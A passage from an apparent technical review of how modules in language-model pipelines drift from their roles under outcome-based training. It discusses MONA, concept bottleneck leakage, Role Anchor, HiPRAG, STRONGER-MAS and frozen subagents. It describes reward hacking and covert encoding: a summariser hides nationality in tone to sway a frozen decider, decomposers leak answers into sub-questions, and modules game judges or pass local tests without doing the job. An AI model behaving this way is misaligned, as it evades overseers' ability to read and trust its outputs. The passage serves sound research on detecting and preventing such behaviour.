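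It is unknown whether this happens in real Optimas pipelines. Wu and colleagues measured final scores and the accuracy of the fitted rewards, but not whether the modules still performed their assigned roles. Cao and colleagues list Optimas among the methods that let a module's role change if the final metric improves, but they did not test it for role drift. A reward fitted to a few dozen pairs might also miss a subtle leak that more data would reveal.

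### Approval from a frozen decider

Farquhar and colleagues did test an outcome-derived reward for leakage. They reused their loan experiment, in which one step summarises an application and the next decides from the summary alone. They again trained the summariser only on the reward for its own step, but this time its approval came from having a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision from the summary, then scoring the result.

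The summariser soon learned to pass on nationality again through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen decider responded to that tone. When Farquhar and colleagues swapped the nationality in an application, the decision changed, as it had after ordinary training.

An example of such a difference in tone comes from ordinary training on the same task. An applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When her application described her as Welsh, the nationality associated with acceptance, the summary presented her finances favourably. Changing only her nationality to English produced a summary warning that she had very little disposable income, though neither summary mentioned her nationality.

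The decider was frozen, so the two steps could not have developed a private code together. The summariser only had to find wording that already swayed the decider. Optimas gives modules more scope to adapt to each other, because it also tunes the later modules and refits the local rewards as the modules change. A private code that emerged gradually could therefore receive a higher local reward at each refit, although no experiment has shown this.

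Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how strongly they depend on outcomes. Having an overseer predict whether an action will be useful, without watching what follows, is among the safest. Letting an AI system finish the task in a simulator and rewarding the step for the result is much less safe, because it creates incentives close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning. Optimas is near the less safe end of the scale because its preference pairs come from running the pipeline's later modules.

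A score can also favour leaks even when nobody runs the later modules. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who bases approval on a prediction market, where traders bet on how well each loan decision will score. A trader who noticed the hint of nationality in a summary would bet on a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why the price had risen.

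## Ways an interface can still carry unintended information

If a developer tunes each module only against its own written specification and drops every score that depends on final results, no module is rewarded for what happens later in the pipeline. Unintended information can still pass between modules, because a receiving module may learn to use patterns that the sender was not rewarded for creating. Tuning may also exploit a fault in a module's specification, or change another module that shares its weights. People can also reintroduce final results by using them to decide which version of a module to keep.

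### What a receiver learns from a locally tuned sender

The best evidence on receivers comes from concept bottleneck models, small pipelines that typically classify images in two stages. The first stage predicts named concepts, such as whether a bird has black wings. The second predicts a label, such as the bird's species, from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training the two stages on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes/no attributes as the concepts:

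| Training | The first stage learns to predict | The second stage learns from | Share of species misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The correct concepts | The correct concepts | 0.240 |
| Sequential | The correct concepts | The finished first stage's predictions | 0.243 |
| Joint | The correct concepts, in a way that also helps to identify the species | The first stage's predictions as they change | 0.199 |
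| Standard network without concepts | – | – | 0.175 |

In both independent and sequential training, the first stage learns only to match the correct concepts, so its training is local. Joint training minimises the species error plus a constant $\lambda$ times the concept error, so it also trains the first stage on the final result. Letting the first stage adjust the concepts in this way closed most of the gap to the standard network.

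*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that a second stage can get far more information out of a sequentially trained first stage than the concepts contain, even though the first stage never sees the labels. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still calls this kind of training a "zero-leakage protocol".

Mahinpei and colleagues invented a dataset of points with two features. Each point belonged to one of three concepts and had a yes/no label, and the boundary between "yes" and "no" cut across the concepts. A network that received the true concepts predicted the label with 74.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained a first stage only to predict the concepts, froze it, and trained a second stage on its raw numerical outputs. The second stage reached 95.9% accuracy, close to the 99.3% of a network that received the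 features directly.

The extra accuracy came from the first stage's "soft" concept scores, each of which depends on how far the point lies from that concept's boundary. Three such scores together show roughly where the point is, so the second stage could draw its own boundary between "yes" and "no". The first stage had not been rewarded for making this possible. The amount of leakage also depended on how the scores were processed, since accuracy fell to 89.5% when a standard function squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1.

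In a more extreme test, the concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the images of handwritten digits included no fours or fives. The correct answer to both questions was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second stage trained on the soft scores still classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

The same thing could happen between language-model modules. Suppose the retriever sends a relevance score with each passage, and the designer intends the scores only for ordering the passages. The reader's contract rewards it for replying "not in the passages" when the evidence is missing. Low scores often accompany missing evidence, so the reader may learn to decline whenever the scores are low, without reading closely. If the developer then switches to a retriever that scores on a different scale, the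 reader could start declining answerable questions, even though both retrievers meet the same contract.

### Hard labels and correct training inputs

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that the soft scores $\hat c$ give about the label $y$ beyond what the hard concepts $c$ already give:

$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c).$$

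Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the first stage passes on only correct yes/no answers, $\hat c$ equals $c$ and the leakage is zero.

One way to reduce leakage is to convert each score into a hard label. Scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes", which removes the information about distance from the boundary. Another way is independent training, in which the second stage learns only from correct concepts and so can't learn what small variations in the first stage's scores mean. In the retrieval example, the developer could remove the relevance scores or train the reader on passages that people have labelled.

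A receiver can still learn more from hard labels than a designer expects when there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used which side each image fell on as a meaningless yes/no concept. The accuracy of predicting whether a digit was even was 55.8% with the hard label for one such concept, 78.3% with hard labels for a hundred, and 92.4% with soft scores for the same hundred. Each hard label was correct, so this is not leakage under the definition above, but a person reading the hundred labels would not guess that together they help predict whether the digit is even.

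Independent training also has a drawback. Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* that the second stage learns from correct concepts but then has to work with predicted ones, which may be wrong. A reader trained only on the labelled passages would likewise not have been trained on the results of a failed search.

This mismatch did little harm in Koh and colleagues' experiments. On the bird photographs, independent and sequential training produced almost the same error. On a task of grading arthritis from knee x-rays, the typical error was 0.435 with independent training and 0.418 with sequential training, a difference within the variation between runs. A developer who expects more harm could add random mistakes to the training inputs. The receiver would then learn to handle bad inputs, and because the mistakes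 are random, they would not give it hints about the answer.

### Leakage tests from 2025 and 2026

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to detect because it does not directly lower performance. Researchers have therefore recently developed separate tests for it.

In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) shuffled the concept labels among the training images, so the labels carried no information about the image or its class. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a model with hard concepts then had 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. A model whose second stage takes continuous scores reached 65.3%, almost as high as with the correct labels. This model trains its stages in sequence, so the result is the same effect that Mahinpei and colleagues found, but much larger.

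The hard model had little chance of doing well in this test. With random labels, the best guess for a concept is the same for every image, so the model's yes/no answers hardly vary. Park's other test is more informative. It uses models trained on the real concept labels and replaces their predicted concepts with the correct ones. The hard model's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%, but accuracy fell sharply for the model that reads continuous scores.

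Developers can check a pipeline for unintended information by giving the reader module hand-picked passages that meet the retriever's specification. If the reader's accuracy falls, it was probably relying on something in the retriever's usual output that the specification doesn't cover.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, score the leakage of each concept $i$ by comparing how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the label:

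$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right).$$

The score was close to zero for independently trained models with hard concepts. Among jointly trained soft models, leakage was higher in 14 of 15 comparisons when Parisini and colleagues removed some of the concepts the task needed, and in 7 of 9 comparisons when the second stage was too simple for the task. Giving more weight to the concept error reduced the leakage but never eliminated it. A designer can therefore make leakage less likely by ensuring that the interface can represent everything the next module needs.

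An interface can carry a lot of unintended information when its concept set is incomplete. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on PartImageNet, which has 158 classes but only 40 concepts, all object parts. The correct concepts identify the class about 12% of the time. Models with hard concepts reached 9% to 10% class accuracy, while those with soft concepts reached 71% to 75%, so most of the soft models' success came from information outside the concepts' meaning. A developer who checked only the local score would have seen no difference, because all six models predicted the concepts with at least 98% accuracy. At least one of the soft designs trains both stages together, so these figures show how much a soft interface can carry rather than how much it carries under local tuning.

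A low leakage score does not prove that an interface works as intended. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one design, compared with 0.0523 for a standard concept bottleneck model. That design scored low because it predicts the label from the image and bypasses its concepts. A reader that answers from memory would score just as low on this kind of test.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault, because real concept lists are usually incomplete. Without the concept "scales", for example, a model will struggle to recognise reptiles. Models that limit leakage, including independently trained ones, lose more accuracy when concepts are missing. Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if the model still gives the right label when people supply the correct concepts, and proposes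 training models for that situation too.

Parisini and colleagues describe a case in which a model's first stage predicts concepts from a biopsy, including the tumour's grade, and its second stage uses them to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this, so it learns to encode that information in the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes what the second stage infers about the spread.

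In this case the designer could add a field for the spread of the cancer, which would keep the information and let the doctor see it. The disagreement matters most when nobody can name what is missing, because the designer then has to choose between a more accurate pipeline and messages that people can take at face value.

### Passing the local test without doing the job

Local tuning rewards a module for its score, so the module can learn to exploit any gap between the score and the job it is meant to do. This can still happen within each step under MONA, as when a model wrote code that recognised the test inputs.

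Five of the six models that Alshami and colleagues tested on bird photographs predicted the attributes with 95% to 96% accuracy. But on synthetic images in which one attribute of a bird had been replaced by another, all six models detected the new attribute only 28% to 34% of the time, worse than chance. They seem to have memorised which attributes go with which species instead of detecting each attribute in the image.

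The labels may have encouraged this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote, so if most photographs of crows showed black wings, they marked every crow as having black wings. A first stage can then predict the wing label correctly by recognising a crow from its beak, and still score full marks against the specification.

Such a module does the second stage's job and passes on the species encoded as attributes. It can do this because 112 yes/no answers can carry up to 112 bits, and naming one of 200 species takes fewer than 8. Neither hard labels nor independent training would prevent it, because the correct labels themselves identify the species. The designer would need a better specification, such as one that includes birds with unusual combinations of attributes.

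A fallible judge creates a similar problem, and checking the judge before training may not reveal it. Suppose 99% of a query writer's queries are good, and the other 1% are long-winded and miss the point. A model judge accepts 90% of the good queries but 95% of the long-winded ones, because they sound thorough. Before training, the judge is right about 89% of the time, which might seem acceptable.

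But long-winded queries score higher on average, so training makes them more common. The change is slow because the advantage is small, but it never reverses. If nearly every query becomes long-winded, the judge will be right only about 5% of the time, even though the average score will have risen from 90% to 95%. The developer therefore has to keep checking the judge against people's decisions on the module's newest outputs.

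Unlike leakage under end-to-end tuning, this kind of gaming pushes the query writer towards whatever the judge overrates, whether or not that helps the reader.

### When modules share weights

Developers often run several modules on one language model and give each a different prompt. Training one module then changes the weights that the others use. Let $v$ be the shared weights, and suppose a small training step of size $\eta$ raises the reader's local score $s_3$. The query writer's score $s_1$ changes by approximately

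$$\Delta s_1 \approx \eta\, \nabla_v s_1 \cdot \nabla_v s_3.$$

The query writer also improves if the two gradients point in similar directions, but it gets worse if they point in opposite directions, even though its specification and rewards have not changed. A developer who finishes the query writer before training the reader might not notice the decline.

Koh and colleagues measured a helpful effect of this kind. They trained one network to predict both the attributes and the species from shared internal features, without basing the species prediction on the predicted attributes. Its species error was 0.162, compared with 0.175 for the network trained only on species. Learning the attributes had changed the shared weights in a way that made the species easier to predict.

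The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which one model did both steps, is closer to a pipeline of language models. Training with MONA did not teach that model to pass on nationality. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single task with two steps. Neither experiment measures how often training a reader makes a query writer depart from its contract.

When modules share weights, final results can also affect earlier modules indirectly. A reader's local score may depend on whether its answer matches a reference, and each update based on that score also changes the query writer. As under MONA, however, these changes are side effects, so they do not consistently favour leaks.

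Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the shared model and giving each module its own small set of additional weights. Otherwise, they need to repeat every module's acceptance test whenever the shared weights change.

### Choosing between versions by final results

Suppose a developer tunes 64 versions of a query writer locally and installs the one that gives the pipeline its highest accuracy. The size of this outcome pressure has a simple limit. Identifying one of $N$ versions takes $\log_2 N$ bits, so choosing the best of 64 supplies at most

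$$\log_2 64 = 6 \text{ bits}$$

of information about final results. The true figure is lower if chance differences in the test partly decide the winner.

The same limit applies to the probability of a flaw. If a version picked at random leaks answers with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of the 64 versions leaks is at most $64p$. The selected version's chance of leaking is therefore also at most $64p$, however much leaking raises the final score. If one version in a million leaks by accident, selection raises the risk to at most 64 in a million.

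Six bits are enough to bring out a common flaw, however. If one version in 64 leaks and a leaking version always wins, the chance that the developer installs one is

$$1 - \left(\frac{63}{64}\right)^{64} \approx 0.63,$$

compared with less than 2% for a random choice. Selection is therefore more likely to find a simple habit, such as adding a guess to the query, than a private code that depends on many unusual word choices at once.

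The information supplied by selection accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose the developer trains 64 new variants of the winner and selects again. After $R$ rounds, the choices have supplied up to $6R$ bits, and a flaw can be up to $64^R$ times as likely as it would be if every choice had been random. With three rounds that factor is 262,144, so a flaw with a one-in-a-million chance could reach a probability of about 26%. With enough rounds, the procedure becomes end-to-end tuning by trial and error, even if every version was trained locally.

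Developers routinely apply this pressure when they choose training settings. Park chose each model's settings by its final accuracy on a validation set. For the main model, the grid allowed 270 combinations, so that choice alone could supply about 8.1 bits. Those models also trained on the final label, but in a pipeline with local tuning, selection might be the only source of outcome pressure.

A developer can limit how much information final results supply by choosing between versions on their local scores and using final results only for a pass-or-fail check at the end. One such check supplies at most one bit. Repeating it until a version passes supplies more, so it helps to record every comparison of final results, including those that led to no change.

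Rewriting a specification can introduce much more unintended information. A new rule of 20 words, each chosen from a vocabulary of about a thousand, can carry up to 200 bits. Suppose a developer notices that the pipeline does better when queries name a country, and adds the rule "include the most likely country" to the query writer's contract. Local tuning will then train the query writer to guess a country, and it will score well locally for doing so.

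Counting bits gives no useful protection here, so the developer has to rely on reviewers to read the rule and reject it. Review is a weaker safeguard if a language model reads the failed runs and their reference answers and then drafts many revisions, because reviewers may approve them without working out what information each one lets through.

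## Training on final results while holding modules to their roles

Developers who want the accuracy of training on final results can keep the final reward and try to limit its effect on each module's job. Some researchers penalise changes in how a module responds to its role prompt. Others add rewards for good work within a role, or freeze some modules. All these methods still train at least one module on the final reward.

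### Anchoring a module to its role prompt

Cao and colleagues designed a penalty called Role Anchor for the two pipelines in which they had measured role drift. They assumed that the role prompt's effect on the model before reinforcement learning is a good proxy for the job the designer intended, so the penalty needs no judge or labelled examples.

They measure that effect by comparing the model's predictions under the role prompt $s_r$ and a neutral prompt $s_0$. The reader's role prompt tells it to use the retrieved passages and to say so if they do not support an answer, while its neutral prompt only asks for a concise answer. If $h$ is the text so far and $a$ is a possible next token (a word or part of a word), the role utility is

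$$u(h,a) = \log p(a \mid h, s_r) - \log p(a \mid h, s_0).$$

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely. Role Anchor then subtracts the average utility over a set $C$ of candidate tokens, which are the five that the current model considers most likely:

$$\bar u(h,a) = u(h,a) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{a' \in C} u(h,a').$$

The penalty for module $k$ is the average squared difference between these centred utilities and those of a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning:

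$$L_k = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{a \in C}\left(\bar u(h,a) - \bar u_{\text{ref}}(h,a)\right)^2\right].$$

Training maximises the final reward minus the penalties, $\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\sum_k L_k$. A larger $\lambda$ keeps each module's response to its role prompt closer to the original, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ordinary end-to-end training.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the decomposer has written "What is the population of" and the next token can only be "#1", "Nepal" or "the". The placeholder "#1" respects the role, and "Nepal" leaks an answer. The table gives made-up probabilities for the three tokens, in that order:

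| Decomposer | Neutral prompt | Role prompt | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0 |
| Ignores the role prompt | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Leaks less under both prompts | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.04, 0.08 | 0 |
| Leaks more under both prompts | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 | 0.23, 0.63, 0.14 | 0 |
| Leaks less under the role prompt only | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.71 |

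Before training, the role prompt multiplies the probability of "#1" by 1.6 and that of "Nepal" by 0.25, and leaves "the" unchanged. The logarithms of these factors are 0.47, −1.39 and 0. Their mean is −0.31, so the centred utilities are 0.78, −1.08 and 0.31. If the decomposer comes to ignore its role prompt, all three utilities become zero and the penalty is

$$\frac{0.78^2 + 1.08^2 + 0.31^2}{3} \approx 0.62.$$

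The decomposer that leaks less under both prompts shows why centring is needed. Its role prompt still favours "#1" over "Nepal" by the same ratio as before. But probabilities must add up to 1, so all three factors shrink by the same proportion and each logarithm falls by 0.24. Centring reduces the resulting penalty from about 0.06 to zero, so training doesn't discourage a useful improvement.

Role Anchor preserves the difference that the prompt makes, so it does not limit a change that affects behavior under both prompts equally. For example, a decomposer that leaks more under both prompts names Nepal 63% of the time under its role prompt, up from 10%, and incurs no penalty. Whether training produces such a change is an empirical question.

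### Results in two pipelines

Cao and colleagues first checked that the role prompts affected the base models. The reader followed swapped evidence in 65.9% of cases with its role prompt and 58.0% with the neutral one. The decomposer's role prompt lowered the share of sub-questions containing a correct answer's name from 21% to 13%. The researchers recommend rewriting a prompt that fails this check, because the anchor would otherwise have nothing useful to preserve.

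They then trained both pipelines with three random seeds, using $\lambda = 0.05$ for the retrieval pipeline and $\lambda = 1$ for the decomposer pipeline:

| Pipeline | Measure | Without the anchor | With the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Accuracy | 0.447 | 0.380 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy after evidence was swapped | 0.589 | 0.869 |
| Retrieval | Accuracy with an unrelated passage | 0.187 | 0.030 |
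| Decomposer | Accuracy | 0.550 | 0.297 |
| Decomposer | Sub-questions that name a correct answer | 0.596 | 0.143 |
| Decomposer | Accuracy without passages | 0.050 | 0.080 |

The anchored reader followed its evidence about as well as it had before reinforcement learning, and it almost never answered correctly from an unrelated passage. The decomposer's leaks also stayed near their original level, so training did not exploit the gap in the penalty in this case. But that level was 14%, and the role prompt explicitly forbids leaks. A local specification would count every leak as a failure, whereas Role Anchor only discourages the decomposer from getting worse.

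The anchor lowered accuracy by 6.7 percentage points in the retrieval pipeline and 25.3 in the decomposer pipeline. It also lengthened training by roughly a fifth, because the frozen copy has to make predictions under both prompts.

For the decomposer pipeline, Cao and colleagues report that 86% of the gain from training disappears with the anchor, with a spread of 19 percentage points across seeds. They average the percentage lost in each seed. The average gains themselves were 0.310 without the anchor and 0.057 with it, which gives a loss of

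$$1 - \frac{0.057}{0.310} \approx 82\%.$$

On the 200 test questions, those gains amount to about 62 and 11 more correct answers.

In a separate comparison of anchor strengths, the same setting of $\lambda = 1$ reached an accuracy of 0.35 instead of 0.297. With the same starting accuracy and unanchored gain, anchoring would then remove about 65% of that gain. Most of the gain disappears in each of these calculations, but the exact share is uncertain.

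In the comparison of anchor strengths, setting $\lambda = 0.02$ also improved the retrieval pipeline, raising evidence-following from 0.75 to 0.90 and accuracy from 0.34 to 0.41. Cao and colleagues suggest that mild enforcement can improve performance when the reader's memory is less reliable than the passages. However, the unanchored accuracy of 0.34 is well below the 0.447 in their main results, and even the anchored accuracy of 0.41 is lower. The gain in accuracy is about 12 of 176 questions, so the comparison needs repeating with more seeds before anyone relies on it.

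### Does the lost accuracy measure role violation?

Cao and colleagues describe the loss in accuracy as a diagnostic for how much of a pipeline's improvement depends on modules leaving their roles. This interpretation is correct only if the penalty blocks nothing but role violations, and the three-token example shows that it can block other changes too. A decomposer that leaks less under its role prompt, while its behaviour under the neutral prompt stays the same, incurs a penalty of 0.71. This is more than the penalty for ignoring the role prompt altogether, because the squared difference penalizes a stronger response to the prompt as well as a weaker one.

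The results for different anchor strengths also fit the diagnostic reading poorly. As $\lambda$ rose in the decomposer pipeline, leaks fell almost steadily, but accuracy dropped at intermediate values and then partly recovered at $\lambda = 1$. The intermediate settings had more leaks and lower accuracy than the strongest one, so the reduction in leaks cannot explain all of their lost accuracy. Cao and colleagues suggest that only a strong anchor forces the decomposer to find a legitimate way to split questions. Chance differences between runs could also produce the pattern.

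The weight changes are their main evidence that the anchor does not simply suppress learning. They averaged the unanchored updates from the epochs when drift was strongest and called the result the drift direction. Without the anchor, the alignment of each epoch's updates with this direction was 0.50 for the decomposer and 0.22 for the reader, where 0 means no alignment. With the anchor, it was −0.06 and 0.006.

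But the average includes everything the modules learned in those epochs, useful or not. Unanchored updates align with it partly because they were used to compute it, while updates from a different training run would rarely align closely with any given direction in so large a space of weights. The figures show that anchored training moved the weights in a different direction, but not that role violation was the only thing it left out.

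The average similarity between successive updates of the anchored decomposer also fell from 0.36 to 0.07, compared with a fall from 0.32 to 0.20 for the reader. Cao and colleagues infer that the decomposer had little left to learn once the anchor prevented leaking. This is plausible given how weak its solver was, but a penalty that blocked useful learning would produce the same pattern. The reader's results support their view better, since its pipeline still improved with the anchor. A more direct test for the decomposer would be to penalise only sub-questions that name an answer and check whether accuracy rises above 0.297.

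Role Anchor needs the model's token probabilities, a frozen reference copy of the model and weights that the developer can train. That rules out models available only through a provider's interface, components such as a keyword retriever, and modules whose prompts are being tuned, including those in pipelines built with DSPy's prompt search. Cao and colleagues think the idea could extend to vision modules or robot controllers that receive a task description as input, but they have not tested this.

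### Adding a role reward to the team's reward

Other researchers reward each module both for the final result and for its own work. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *STRONGER-MAS*, give agent $i$ the reward

$$r_{t,i} = \alpha\, r_t^{\text{team}} + r_{t,i}^{\text{loc}}$$

at turn $t$, with $\alpha = 1$. In their programming task, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. Both revise their work until the program passes the tests or they run out of turns. The team reward is the share of the dataset's trusted tests that the program passes. The tester's local reward depends mainly on whether a known correct program passes the tests it wrote.

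The coder's local reward also gives 80% of its weight to the trusted tests and the rest to whether the program loads and runs, so 1.8 of the 2 points the coder can earn depend on the outcome metric. The local reward mostly repeats the team reward, though a developer who sees the two listed separately might assume that the local one independently checks the coder's role.

Even a truly independent role reward has to outweigh the benefit of breaking the role. In the earlier example with two options, a leaking sub-question raises the chance of a correct final answer from 30% to 90%. Suppose a judge gives 1 point for a sub-question that looks plain and 0 for a leak it detects, and that it detects a share $d$ of leaks. Leaking then gains $0.6\alpha$ in team reward and loses $d$ in role reward, so plain sub-questions pay better only if

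$$d > 0.6\alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, tuning favours plain sub-questions only if the judge catches more than 60% of leaks. Under purely local tuning, where $\alpha = 0$, catching even a few would be enough, provided the judge never rejects a plain sub-question by mistake.

The team reward can also help modules do their jobs. Zhao and colleagues describe an example from Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, in which one agent computes a path for the box and another decides how the robot should move. Before training, the second agent sent the robot along the box's path and ran it into a wall. After training on the combined reward, it used the path as the designer intended, moving the robot behind the box and pushing.

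Zhao and colleagues argue that agents must be trained together to work together. Their evidence comes from a route-planning task on a ten-by-ten grid, where one agent writes code to find a route and the other checks it and chooses the moves. Two 1.7-billion-parameter agents trained separately solved 11% and 14.5% of tasks on their own, and 16% when combined. A pair trained together solved 96%.

This large gap doesn't measure how much local tuning hurts performance, because the agents trained alone had each learned to solve the whole task, without practice in using the other's messages. A locally tuned pair would train on a specification of those messages and on realistic examples of them.

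Zhao and colleagues also swapped the two jointly trained models between roles, and success fell from 96% to 6%. They conclude that the models had learned distinct and complementary functions. But a query writer and a reader that both met their contracts perfectly would also fail if they traded places, so the result doesn't show that each model kept to its assigned job. Pairing one of the models with a partner from a separate training run would be more informative, because it could reveal conventions that only the original pair shares.

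In a further experiment, they rewarded agents only for final success and correctly formatted output. Success fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on route planning, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku. The detailed rewards therefore added little on these tasks. But the experiment doesn't show the effect of the role rewards alone, because it also replaced the team's gradual reward for progress with an all-or-nothing one. Both versions rewarded every agent for the team's results.

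### Rewarding good steps only when the answer is right

*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward for good steps depend on the final answer. It trains one language model to work through a question step by step, at each step either searching Wikipedia or relying on information stored in its weights. The same weights therefore serve as both query writer and reader.

To detect an unnecessary search, they give the model the search query as an ordinary question, without the retrieved passages. If a second model judges that the reply agrees with the step's conclusion, the search was unnecessary. For a step without a search, a verifier model checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct. An error suggests that the model should have searched.

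Let $A$ be 1 if the final answer is correct and $F$ be 1 if the format is correct, with both 0 otherwise. If $N_{\text{good}}$ of the $N$ steps pass their checks, the reward is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{N_{\text{good}}}{N}.$$

An answer in the correct format earns between 1 and 1.4 if it is right, depending on the steps, and 0.2 if it is wrong, even if every step was sound. Wu and colleagues prioritized the answer over the steps so that the model first learns to answer correctly and does not avoid searching just to collect the bonus.

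This condition weakens the bonus when good steps rarely lead to correct answers. Suppose the decomposer with two options receives 1 for a correct final answer, plus a bonus $b$ if its sub-question was also plain. Plain sub-questions have the higher expected reward only if $0.3(1+b) > 0.9$, which requires $b > 2$. If the bonus did not depend on the answer, any $b$ above 0.6 would be enough. A bonus of 0.4 would leave leaking as the better option under either rule, though Wu and colleagues did not design theirs to prevent leaks.

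The bonus worked well for its intended purpose. Wu and colleagues compared training with and without it for six combinations of model and training algorithm, and averaged the results over seven question-answering benchmarks. Accuracy, meaning the share of responses that contain the reference answer, rose by 4.8 to 11.2 percentage points across the six combinations. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the GRPO algorithm, it rose from 61.2% to 67.2%. Unnecessary searches fell from 5.2% to 2.3% of all searches, and errors in steps without a search fell from 43.3% to 32.6%.

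The improvement depended on checking for both kinds of mistake. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy was 59.3% without a bonus and 64.1% with the full one. When Wu and colleagues rewarded the model only for avoiding unnecessary searches, it searched too little. Accuracy fell to 58.8%, and errors in steps without a search rose from 47.5% to 52.7%. Raising the weight of the full bonus from 0.4 to 0.6 also lowered accuracy, to 62.5%.

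The checks also differ from the reader's contract described earlier. The contract requires answers to come from the passages, but HiPRAG counts a search as unnecessary when the model could have answered without it. Skipping those searches saves time on stable facts, but the designer may want a search every time for facts that change, such as a company's prices.

### Freezing some of the modules

A module cannot drift if its weights stay fixed during training. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator that divides a task among subagents working in parallel. The subagents were frozen copies of the model from earlier in its training, and the orchestrator received their outputs as information from its environment.

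The team froze the subagents to make learning more reliable. A shared reward would have given each subagent a noisy signal, and the team also wanted to avoid the instability of training everything at once. They did not present freezing as a way to preserve roles.

The orchestrator's reward was

$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

The last term measures success on the whole task. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it otherwise tended to settle into using only one agent. The orchestrator could easily exploit that reward by creating many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second term rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The team gradually reduced both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so the orchestrator was rewarded for the final result throughout training and, by the end, for nothing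 else.

On searches that require collecting many items, this system raised F1 from a single agent's 72.8% to 79.0% and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. The comparison doesn't show how much freezing the subagents hurt performance, because it includes no version in which they were trained too. The company has kept the method for its next model, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes an orchestrator for Kimi K2.6 that directs up to 300 subagents.

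Zarov and colleagues contrast this design with their own, in which every agent trains on the shared reward. Their model's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during reinforcement learning, so training can succeed without frozen subagents, though every agent's habits can then change.

The opposite arrangement freezes the module that writes the answer and trains the one that searches. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes a system called s3 that rewards its search module with the difference

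$$\text{accuracy with its documents} - \text{accuracy with documents from a basic search},$$

where the same frozen model answers in both cases. As with the wonderful life utility, the subtraction leaves the ranking of the module's choices unchanged. The search module is therefore under full outcome pressure and could learn to select passages that sway this particular answerer, even if other passages are more relevant.

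Freezing protects a role only if the developer freezes the right module. In the retrieval pipeline that Cao and colleagues trained, the reader came to neglect its passages, and freezing it after the supervised stage would have prevented that. In their other pipeline, the decomposer leaked answers into its sub-questions. Freezing the solver would not have removed the incentive to leak, since a fixed solver also does better when a sub-question contains the answer. Freezing the decomposer would have prevented further leaks, but then any improvement would have had to come from the much smaller solver.

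## What performance is given up, and who would accept the loss

Role Anchor removed most of the accuracy the decomposer pipeline had gained in training, but that pipeline had an unusually weak solver. Other comparisons found smaller losses. The closest test of local against end-to-end tuning on a single pipeline used a retriever and a reader. The final scores differed by about one point, and local tuning took roughly half as long.

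### Where losses and gains come from

In theory, end-to-end tuning can't do worse on its own metric. If local tuning arrives at a configuration $v^{\text{loc}}$, end-to-end tuning could choose the same one, so

$$\max_v \mathbb{E}[R(v)] \ge \mathbb{E}[R(v^{\text{loc}})].$$

But the left-hand side describes the best possible configuration, which a developer with limited data and time may not find. A locally tuned pipeline can perform better if end-to-end tuning gets stuck on a poor configuration or produces one that works on the training questions but fails on new ones.

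Local tuning loses performance when a specification leaves out something a later module needs, as with the retriever that returns three copies of one passage. It also loses performance when one module could have made up for another's weakness. If the reader module tends to confuse the country where Angry Birds launched with the country where its developer is based, end-to-end tuning could teach the query writer to write queries that rarely retrieve passages about the developer. Local tuning doesn't reward the query writer for this. Specifications also omit useful strategies that nobody has thought of.

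The main gain from tuning against local specifications is clearer feedback. Suppose a good query leads to a correct answer in 60% of runs and a poor one in 40%. If a developer runs each once and compares the final results, the good query wins 36% of the time, the poor one wins 16%, and the rest are ties. Nearly a third of the comparisons with a winner favor the poor query. A judge who compares the queries directly also makes mistakes, but chance variation in the later modules doesn't cause them.

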